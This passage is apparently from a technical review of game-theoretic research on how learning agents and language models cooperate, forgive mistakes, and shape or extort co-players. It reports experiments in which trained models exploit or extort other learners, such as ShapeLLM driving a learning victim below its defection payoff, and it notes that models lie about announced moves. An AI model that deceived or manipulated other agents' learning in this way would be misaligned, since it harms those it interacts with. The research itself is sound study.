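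In mixed groups, Llama earned much less than the other models. One Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 earned 0.82 a round while the others earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 and the others 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though Llama was shown everyone's orders after each round. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, which the other two models do not. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements, which supports this explanation. But Llama also ordered cheap meals among its own copies when they had announced expensive ones, so part of its loss may come from cooperating regardless of the announcements.

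When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they ordered expensive meals throughout. At first they lied about their orders, but by the fourth round they announced them truthfully, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. The ratings measured how predictable the other players were, not how cooperative they were.

### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Even two cooperative players can stop cooperating with each other if they sometimes make the opposite move to the one they intended. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other player copies that defection, while the first copies the other's cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round, until one of them makes another mistake.

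The second slip can go either way. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both are now defecting, and they continue until another slip starts the alternation again. Any slip ends any of these spells, so all of them last equally long on average. Every other spell is alternation, and the rest are divided equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Over time, the players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average

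(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The average eventually falls that far however rare the mistakes are, but it takes longer when they are rarer. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of error, the pair still averages 2.94 over the first ten rounds and 2.62 over the first hundred, so an experiment with ten-round games would hardly reveal the problem.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after a defection. If g is too high, a co-player can profit by defecting on purpose. Defecting once gains 2 points. If the co-player then returns to cooperation, it risks one round of retaliation, in which it earns 0 instead of 3. This happens with probability 1 − g, so the expected loss is 3(1 − g). Defecting once does not pay if

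3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which simplifies to g ≤ 1/3.

Defecting forever would earn 1 + 4g a round, which exceeds 3 only when g is above 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so generous tit-for-tat can forgive up to one defection in three. Discounting lowers this limit to 1 − 2/(3δ), or about 0.26 when δ is 0.9, because the punishment comes a round after the defection.

When g is 1/3 and the error rate is 1 per cent, two generous players have an average payoff of 2.97 a round in the long run. A mistake starts the same alternation, but it lasts only about three rounds before one of them forgives. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that pairs of generous strategies of this kind always return to mutual cooperation, whereas pairs using tit-for-tat or grim may not.

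Forgiveness also needs to be random, because a co-player can exploit forgiveness it can predict. Tit for two tats, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes as another fix for tit-for-tat, defects only after two defections in a row. A co-player can therefore defect every other round without being punished, and average 4 per round. Against generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, alternating in this way averages only 3, the same as always cooperating.

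Generous tit-for-tat does not depend on why a co-player defected. An agent that estimated the reason could forgive more selectively. Suppose nine in ten co-players defect only by mistake, in 1 per cent of rounds, and the rest defect in 10 per cent of rounds. After nine cooperative moves and one defection, Bayes' rule gives a 68 per cent chance that the co-player defects only by mistake. After a second defection in the next round, the chance falls to 18 per cent, so the agent could reasonably forgive the first defection but not the second.

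*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) develops this idea for agents that infer what a co-player meant from what it did. It also finds that above a certain level of noise, two agents that both make such inferences both err and fail to cooperate. *From Apology to Action* (2026) sets up Prisoner's Dilemma games in which language models can apologise before their next move. Models often don't do what they announce, so an apology is useful evidence only if cooperation usually follows it.

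### Language models and mistakes

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly reverses language models' moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and measures how well they recover. In the closest experiment, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it started cooperating again. This shows that GPT-4 could forgive when given that explanation, but not that it could distinguish a mistake from a deliberate defection.

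Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament in which they kept adding a player that moved at random. After a co-player had exploited it, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 23 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending. Gemini did so 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent. They describe this as learning to forgive in a noisy environment, which is doubtful because the models remembered nothing between matches and so could not have known that a random player kept returning. The ordinary tournament also contained random players until its last phase. Moreover, forgiving a random player is not a good idea, since the best response to it is always to defect.

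The same study measured how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes, which gives a rough idea of how the model would cope with mistakes. The table uses the rates from a final tournament that included Claude 3 Haiku, on the assumption that they stay fixed. The models' own occasional unprovoked defections serve as errors, while the two standard strategies have a 1 per cent error rate.

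| Player | Cooperates after being exploited | Average of two copies | Earned by a co-player that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1% | 2.25 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 2.30 | 1.57 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 34% | 2.97 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 2.89 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 2.95 | 3.06 |

Two copies of Gemini would do little better than two tit-for-tat players because they rarely recover from a defection. Two copies of Claude would recover quickly, but a co-player could earn more by always defecting against Claude (3.06 a round) than by always cooperating (2.94). Of the three, GPT-4o-mini best balances forgiveness with resistance to exploitation. It forgives a single defection fairly often but cooperates only 16 per cent of the time after mutual defection, so a persistent defector gains much less than against Claude.

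These figures are only a rough guide. The rates combine all the co-players in that tournament, including a random one, and the matches averaged about ten rounds, which is too short to reach a long-run average. A single rate also can't show whether a model reacts differently to one defection after long cooperation than to repeated defection.

Language models might themselves be a source of noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' play in ten-round games with standard strategies and found that the models departed from the closest strategy in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds. If these departures were random errors, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.65 points a round over ten rounds at the lower error rate and 2.37 at the higher. But some departures may be deliberate, or the models may not be following any of those strategies. A direct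 test would be to reverse a known share of moves and check whether models forgive the resulting defections more readily than those a co-player chose.

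## Training agents to influence how a co-player learns

A naive learner treats its co-player as fixed, even though the games they play now partly determine the co-player's next policy. Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for this influence. The agent still maximises only its own payoff, but it may learn to cooperate because defecting now would teach the co-player to defect later. It may also learn to exploit the way the co-player learns. Researchers have produced both results with closely related methods.

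### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), alongside their experiments with naive learners. A LOLA agent changes its parameters to earn more against the policy the co-player will have after one more naive learning step, instead of against the co-player's current policy.

To do this, LOLA adds a term to the usual policy gradient. The term is the product of:

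- η, the size of the co-player's learning step;
- the change in the agent's payoff when the co-player's parameters change;
- the change in the co-player's learning direction when the agent's parameters change.

Anticipating the co-player's learning doesn't help produce cooperation in a single-round game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the agent cooperates with probability p, the slope of the co-player's expected payoff with respect to its own cooperation probability is −(1 + p). The co-player therefore learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more, and LOLA's extra term, −η(4 − p), pushes the agent further towards defection. To make cooperation worth learning, the agent must be able to reward it in later rounds.

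In a repeated game, the agent can react to the co-player's last move. Let a be its probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperates, and b its probability after the co-player defects. Suppose both are 0.5, and the co-player cooperates half the time whatever happens. In long-run averages, the slopes for the agent are:

| | Usual slope | LOLA's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| **a (after cooperation)** | −0.75 | +10.5η |
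| **b (after defection)** | −0.75 | −14η |

The usual update lowers the probabilities a and b equally, so the agent never becomes reciprocal. LOLA's term raises a and lowers b, because both changes make cooperation more profitable for the co-player. If η is above about 0.07, a rises overall, and the agent moves towards tit-for-tat.

The experiments support this. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, in the same repeated games in which naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues report an 81.0 per cent probability of playing tit-for-tat for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for naive learners. The 20.8 per cent can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, since nearly all the naive runs ended in defection. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

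In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents normally have direct access to the co-player's parameters. When they had to infer the parameters from the co-player's moves, the share fell to about 60 per cent.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the row agent's average payoff.

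| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more in both columns, so a self-interested developer would choose it whatever other developers did. The same is not true of agents trained on the sum of both payoffs. But when LOLA plays a naive learner, they share the gains unequally, with LOLA earning −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

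### The limits of LOLA

LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which is wrong when the co-player also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. Earlier researchers suggested that this behavior may be why LOLA can also move agents away from a stable solution they have already reached. Foerster and colleagues tried an agent that assumed its co-player was using LOLA, but it earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned.

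The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle for language models. LOLA's extra term depends on how each of the agent's parameters affects the slope for each of the co-player's parameters, so the number of parameter pairs grows with the square of the model's size. Two models with 7 billion parameters each have about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models for this reason. Estimates of these second-order effects from sampled games are also very noisy.

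LOLA also accounts for only the co-player's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which accounts for many updates by treating the learning process as a larger game. Each step of this larger game is a complete episode of the original game. The shaping agent chooses its policy for the episode, receives the episode's total payoff as a reward, and then faces a co-player that has updated its policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the larger game, so M-FOS doesn't need second derivatives or a formula for how the co-player learns.

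According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents commonly exploit the naive learners they train with, but two M-FOS agents that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

### Rewarding a co-player for what it did earlier

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a method that needs much less computation. They assume that a co-player chooses moves with higher expected returns more often. The agent can then influence the co-player's behavior by changing those returns, without simulating any change to the co-player's parameters.

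Suppose the co-player's move in round three benefited the agent. If the agent helps the co-player in round four, the co-player's return from round three onward goes up, and its training makes it more likely to repeat that move. If the agent harms the co-player, the move becomes less likely. The agent should therefore help the co-player after moves that benefit the agent and harm it after moves that hurt the agent.

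Advantage Alignment does this by changing the score that each move receives in training. In the form that Piche and colleagues use, the score in round t is

A₁(t) + βδ × A₂(t) × [δA₁(t−1) + δ²A₁(t−2) + …].

A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is the co-player's, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket is the sum of the agent's past advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. Training favours moves that benefit the co-player when this sum is positive and moves that harm it when the sum is negative.

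In a two-round game where both players currently cooperate with probability 0.5, each expects 2.25 a round. If the agent cooperates in round two, its expected payoff for that round falls to 1.5 and the co-player's rises to 4, so the advantages are −0.75 for the agent and +1.75 for the co-player. If the agent defects, both signs reverse. With β = 1 and δ = 0.9, the added term is 0.81 times the agent's advantage in round one times the co-player's advantage in round two.

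| Round one (agent, co-player) | Agent's advantage in round one | Score for cooperating in round two | Score for defecting in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | +0.75 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2.25 | −3.94 | +3.94 |
| Defect, cooperate | +2.75 | +3.15 | −3.15 |
| Defect, defect | −1.25 | −2.52 | +2.52 |

Without the added term, cooperating in round two would always score −0.75 and defecting +0.75. With it, the agent learns to copy the co-player's previous move, as in tit-for-tat. It learns to cooperate even after a round in which it defected and the co-player cooperated, because that outcome was also good for the agent.

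The effect depends on β. Piche and colleagues used a β of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and divided the payoffs by 5, which corresponds to a β of 0.1 in this example. That would be too small to reverse the scores after mutual cooperation. The term has more influence in their ten-round games, because the bracket covers more rounds and the advantages also include later payoffs.

Duque and colleagues first tested the method on small recurrent networks, which process a game's history one round at a time. In 16-round games, these networks learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push two players out of a cooperative equilibrium. By the same argument, it does not push two agents that always defect toward cooperation.

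*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, with one such term for each co-player. All the terms use the same sum of the agent's past advantages, so the formula cannot distinguish the co-player that caused a loss from the others.

### Advantage Alignment with language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 7B in the three games where naive training had led to greedy play. The model played against a current copy of itself in half the matches and an earlier copy in the other half. Training took no longer than naive training, about 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split.

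In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against an unconditional defector, they lost only the first round. The table gives the results for the two division games, averaged over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on summed rewards, and the defectors are models trained on their own payoff.

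| Co-player | Split No-Comm (agent / co-player) | Trust-and-Split (agent / co-player) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

Against defectors, the agents earned nearly as much as defectors earn from each other (82.5 and 27.5). Against cooperators, they took noticeably more than an equal share in both games. Tit-for-tat would not do this, so "reciprocal" describes their behavior only roughly. Exploiting a co-player that never retaliates is consistent with the method, since the agent still maximises its own payoff.

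These results also change a developer's incentives. In Trust-and-Split, a developer facing Advantage Alignment agents earns 41.6 with the same kind of agent and 30.0 with one trained only on its own payoff. Against own-payoff agents, the developer earns 26.2 with Advantage Alignment and 27.5 with an own-payoff agent. Advantage Alignment is therefore the better choice if more than about 10 per cent of co-players also use it, or about 2 per cent in Split No-Comm. A developer who expected to meet no Advantage Alignment agents would still do slightly better with an own-payoff agent.

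Prompting alone can achieve some of this. When Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained how, it did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the division games.

### A new learner tries to exploit the agent

Piche and colleagues also froze each trained agent and trained a new agent against it, the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. The new agent learned to cooperate and did not gain an advantage.

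This is the strongest evidence in the study that the agents are robust, because the new agents were free to look for weaknesses rather than follow a fixed strategy. But the new agents learned only by naive training, and a wider search or a more capable model might find an exploit they missed. Piche and colleagues make no claim about worst-case robustness.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed one component at a time and trained three models for each version. The table gives the average payoff per round.

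| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *Greedy play, for comparison* | *1.0* | *82.5* | *27.5* |

Only the alignment term was necessary in all three games. In Split No-Comm, agents cooperated when trained with earlier copies and were greedy without them, but the copies hardly mattered in the other games. Piche and colleagues think the copies keep the agent from adapting too closely to its latest version. Comparing games with the same starting conditions mattered in Trust-and-Split, where the random hands add a lot of noise to the returns, but could not matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every game starts identically.

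If the alignment term's weight, β, is too large, agents can score well through results that are bad for both players, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play, which ranged from 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

### Where training failed

One Prisoner's Dilemma run was unstable, and two of the eight runs in each division game ended in greedy play. The averages above therefore combine two quite different outcomes. If the greedy runs earned the greedy payoff, the other six runs averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, both close to the payoff for full cooperation.

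Some of the trouble was technical. In the poor runs, the probabilities the software used to generate text drifted from those it used for training. The updates became unreliable, and the models began to ignore the required answer format. Better software might prevent some of these failures, but an operator would still need to test each trained model to find out whether it had learned to cooperate.

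Piche and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from another family, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, as the model's choices became increasingly random and its answers malformed. The researchers did not try other settings, so poor tuning may be the cause. The evidence that Advantage Alignment prevents defection comes from only one model family, although naive training led to defection in three.

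The trainer also needs to know the co-player's rewards to compute the co-player's advantages, though the model doesn't need this information after training. The rewards are easy to get when a developer trains a model against copies of itself, but a competitor is unlikely to share its agent's rewards.

### Extortion

LOLA earned more than its naive co-player, and Advantage Alignment agents took extra payoff from cooperators. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how far a player can push such an imbalance without losing the other's cooperation. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes the strategies they found, which depend only on the previous round yet force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs.

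An extortionate strategy uses this to keep a larger share of the gain from cooperation. If the extortion factor is 3, the extortioner gains 3 points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point its co-player gains:

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1).

One strategy with this property cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a co-player that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The co-player averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points per round, and the extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73.

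The co-player can earn at most 1.91 against this extortioner, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. If it always defects, both players earn 1. The co-player receives a quarter of any increase in their combined payoff above 2, so a co-player that maximises its own payoff learns to cooperate fully. With an extortion factor of 1, the players share the gain equally, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies this case with tit-for-tat.

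People could refuse such a bargain out of spite or a sense of fairness. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against programs. When the games were long enough and people knew their co-player was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid.

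Two fixed extortioners each earn 1, the same as two unconditional defectors. If both use a factor of 3, each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The more common extortioners become, the more often they meet each other and earn only 1. This helps explain why extortion does not take over evolving populations, a result that *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews.

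### Shaping a language model as it learns

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, an adaptation of the M-FOS approach to language models. Both players were Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One was a naive learner that updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, so its training reward included the effects of several updates by its co-player. The shaper's prompt contained the last moves and a running count of each outcome, which it could use to track the naive learner's progress.

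With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the remaining naive learner 0.10. An extortion strategy of the kind that Press and Dyson found could earn at most 3.67 in this game. If it earned more, its co-player would earn less than 1 and would do better by always defecting.

The naive learner had therefore not found its best response, and the way the shaper changed during training may explain why. The shaper first reduced its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a time while the naive learner kept cooperating, and then reduced it further. By then the naive learner may have defected so rarely that it had little chance to discover that defection earned a higher reward. Training also penalised both models for moving too far from the original model, which may have slowed the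 naive learner's adaptation.

The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against naive learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, so the result did not depend on an especially trusting co-player. The extra information the shaper received does not alone explain its success, because giving a naive learner a similar count of outcomes within each game did not help it. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and co-players, and a real attacker might not be able to try so many settings against the same target.

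GPT-OSS-120B could be exploited partly because it was frozen and could not adapt. In this experiment, the victim learned throughout, yet it earned less than it would have by always defecting and never learning. An operator who keeps training an agent on its own interactions could therefore make it more vulnerable to exploitation.

The same method can lead to cooperation when the shaper earns the most by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and earned 3.96.

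In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then averaged 5.88, and the naive learner, whose payoffs were unchanged, averaged 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs shifted the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperated and the other player defected. Summed rewards caused the same weakness in Trust-and-Split.

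The shaper therefore learns to steer its co-player towards whichever outcome gives the shaper the most reward. These experiments used one small model that answered with a single token. All of them paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show how two language-model shapers would affect each other.

### Cooperation from a varied pool of co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could learn to cooperate without a special shaping method. Each agent maximised its own payoff. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy drawn at random, and it was not told which kind of co-player it faced. A fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Games lasted 100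 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other, which is surprising because the fixed policies rarely reward cooperation. Over a long game, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7 per cent of policies drawn this way. Weis and colleagues argue that the agents learn from the pool how to work out what a co-player is doing and respond to it, rather than learning to be nice. They tested the rest of their explanation in three steps.

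1. **Inference.** They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify its co-player from the first rounds and switch to the best response during the game, without changing its parameters.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, so the new agent could lead it into cooperating on unequal terms. The new agent learned to extort it.
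3. **Cooperation.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each agent's attempt at extortion made the other more cooperative. Training then reinforced this change, and both moved towards cooperation.

The third step is consistent with the result that two extortioners gain nothing, because that result applies to extortioners that cannot change their policies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two extortioners using the factor-3 strategy above are stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 each. If one starts to cooperate in 10 per cent of the rounds that follow mutual defection, its long-run payoff rises to 1.23 and the other's to 1.70. If the other does the same, both earn 1.73. Each change benefits the player who makes it, so two learners have a reason to start cooperating even if neither cares about the other's payoff.

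This calculation covers only the first steps away from mutual defection, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate fully. Weis and colleagues found that agents did so with their own learning method, Predictive Policy Improvement, in which an agent learns to predict how the game will continue and simulates future rounds to choose better moves. With a standard policy gradient method, pairs of extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. When agents trained with the mixed pool from the start, both methods led to cooperation.

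Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers removed the fixed policies, the agents trained only against another learner and ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the fixed policies but told the agent at the start of each game who its co-player was. With that information, an agent no longer needs to infer a policy from moves, so its co-player has less opportunity to influence it during the game. The co-players in this second experiment were as varied as before, so variety alone was not enough to prevent mutual defection.

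The agents in these experiments were small recurrent networks with 128 internal units, not language models. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to carry over because language models already adapt to what they read in a prompt and learn from diverse data. But a model can adapt to text without finding a best response. Several of the language models in earlier experiments inferred something about a co-player but failed to act on it, and an agent that doesn't reliably respond to its co-player is hard to influence.

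In a partial comparison, Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term but kept earlier copies of the agent as co-players in half the games, and the language models still learned to defect. But earlier copies of one model are much more alike than random policies, and ten rounds leave little time to identify a co-player and influence it. A closer test would train language models in longer games against a pool that includes reciprocal, exploitative and unconditional players, then check whether telling the models who they face makes them defect again.

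## When agents accept the risk of cooperating

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more even against a co-player that is certain to cooperate. In many other situations, cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too, and the only risk is cooperating when they don't. The usual model of this problem is the Stag Hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare.

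### The Stag Hunt

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the two-player game these payoffs:

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both Nash equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning both players earn more in it than in the hare equilibrium. But if the co-player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average and hunting hare always earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 3/4. A player who considers the co-player's two moves equally likely expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, which makes the hare equilibrium risk dominant.

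The slope of a naive learner's payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is 4q − 3, where q is the other learner's probability of hunting stag. If both learners start at 1/2, the slope is −1, so both hunt stag less often. This makes the slope more negative, and they end up always hunting hare. If the starting probabilities are random and each update is proportional to the slope, the pair learns to hunt stag only when the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which happens one time in eight.

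Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on this chance for Stag Hunts in which hare is risk dominant. With the payoffs above, the limit is 7/16, the chance that at least one learner starts above 3/4. The limit falls as the penalty for hunting stag alone grows. In their experiments, a lone stag hunter lost between 5 and 100 points, and agents trained with a standard policy gradient method rarely learned to hunt stag. Naive language-model learners also had trouble learning to hunt stag in the ShapeLLM experiments.

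Once everyone hunts hare, learning leads back to hare after any small change. Skyrms explains that occasional random changes don't help much, because they can also break up a group of stag hunters. With these payoffs, more than three quarters of a large population would have to switch to stag by chance before stag had the higher payoff. If everyone hunts stag, just over a quarter switching to hare is enough to give hare the higher payoff. Stag hunting is more likely to spread when players can choose their partners, because stag hunters then learn to hunt with each other and others can copy their success.

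### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a Stag Hunt

Skyrms also shows that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt if players choose one policy for the whole game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the row player's totals are:

| | Co-player uses tit-for-tat | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

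Tit-for-tat risks 1 point against a defector and gains 16 against another tit-for-tat player. If a share x of co-players uses tit-for-tat, it earns more than always defecting when

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x), which simplifies to x > 1/17.

Cooperation is therefore both payoff dominant and risk dominant here, unlike in the stag hunt. The required share is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), where δ is the discount factor. It rises from 1/5 when δ is 0.75 to 1/2 when δ is 0.6. When δ is below 0.6, always defecting is risk dominant.

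Naive learners usually fail to learn cooperation at δ = 0.9, even though this calculation makes it look easy. The calculation compares two complete policies, while a policy gradient adjusts the probability of each move separately, starting from a policy close to random. Suppose the co-player tosses a coin before each game to choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Tit-for-tat then earns 19.5 on average and always defecting earns 12. If the co-player instead tosses a coin before every round to choose a move, tit-for-tat earns 21.75 and always defecting earns 30. An untrained network behaves much more like the second co-player, so two untrained networks learn to defect when they train against each other.

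After that, neither agent can return to tit-for-tat by changing one move. Cooperating in the first round loses a point, because the co-player does not cooperate in return. Learning to cooperate after the co-player cooperates has no effect, because the co-player never cooperates.

A fixed pool of co-players that includes some tit-for-tat players makes learning easier, but 1 in 17 is too few for the learner to open with cooperation. A defector in such a pool first gains by learning to copy the co-player's last move while still defecting in round one. This raises its total against tit-for-tat from 14 to 26.3 and doesn't change its total against defectors. Opening with cooperation as well would add another 3.7 against tit-for-tat but lose 1 against a defector, so it raises the average total only if more than about one in five co-players use tit-for-tat. With fewer, the learner keeps defecting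 in round one. This is a good response to the pool, but two learners that play this way never cooperate with each other.

The two-policy table also leaves out disagreements about how to share the gains. The forum essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that repeated games have many efficient equilibria, which favour different players. Two players that insist on different equilibria can end up defecting forever, even though either equilibrium would be better for both.

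### Changing rewards during training

Researchers first tried to solve the Stag Hunt by changing what the agents learn from. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the reward

(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × the co-player's payoff.

When α is 0.5, the agent gives its own payoff and the co-player's equal weight. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting hare while the co-player hunts stag scores only 1.5, because the co-player gets nothing. The agent should hunt stag if the probability that the co-player does so is above 3/8, half the previous threshold.

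Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial increases the range of starting points that lead both players to hunt stag. The table shows the size of this range with Skyrms's payoffs, assuming that training moves the two probabilities in proportion to their slopes.

| Agents | Share of starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | 12.5% |
| One prosocial (α = 0.5) | 38% |
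| Both prosocial | 72% |

A developer who controls only one of the agents can therefore improve the result for both. When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on the simple two-move game with slightly different payoffs, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In a grid version, where the stag moves towards the nearest agent, a single prosocial agent helped little. While exploring, agents tended to meet the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

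Coordination was harder in larger groups. Making one agent prosocial helped a lot when it played with four others who did not play with each other, but made little difference when all five played with each other. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on the player who made the least effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, as the summed-reward agents were in Trust-and-Split.

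Tang and colleagues changed the payoffs at random instead. Their method trains a separate pair of agents on each of many altered games, tests every pair in the original game, and keeps the best one. It can then continue training that pair on the original rewards. If the four payoffs are random, then in a quarter of the games hunting stag is the better move whatever the co-player does. Another quarter have both the stag and hare equilibria, and learners reach the stag equilibrium in half of those. About three altered games in eight therefore produce stag hunters, so training on ten games gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair. This chance doesn't depend on how dangerous hunting stag alone is in the original game.

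The method also worked in a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells. Two players catch more by surrounding their prey together, but the larger one can then eat the smaller. When there was no penalty for losing mass, agents trained first on altered rewards and then on the original ones scored 8.9 on average. The best agents from an equal number of ordinary training runs scored 3.3 and did not cooperate.

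Reward randomisation helps agents find a cooperative equilibrium that already exists. It would not help in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because further training on the original payoffs would teach the agents to defect again. It also requires a developer who can train both players together.

### Variance and exploitation

Risk dominance compares average payoffs, so an agent that doesn't dislike risk may still hunt hare because it expects the others to do the same. Avoiding variance is a separate reason to hunt hare. If a co-player hunts stag 80 per cent of the time, hunting stag earns 3.2 on average but earns nothing in one game out of five. An agent that prefers a guaranteed 3 from hunting hare gives up 0.2 on average to avoid that variance.

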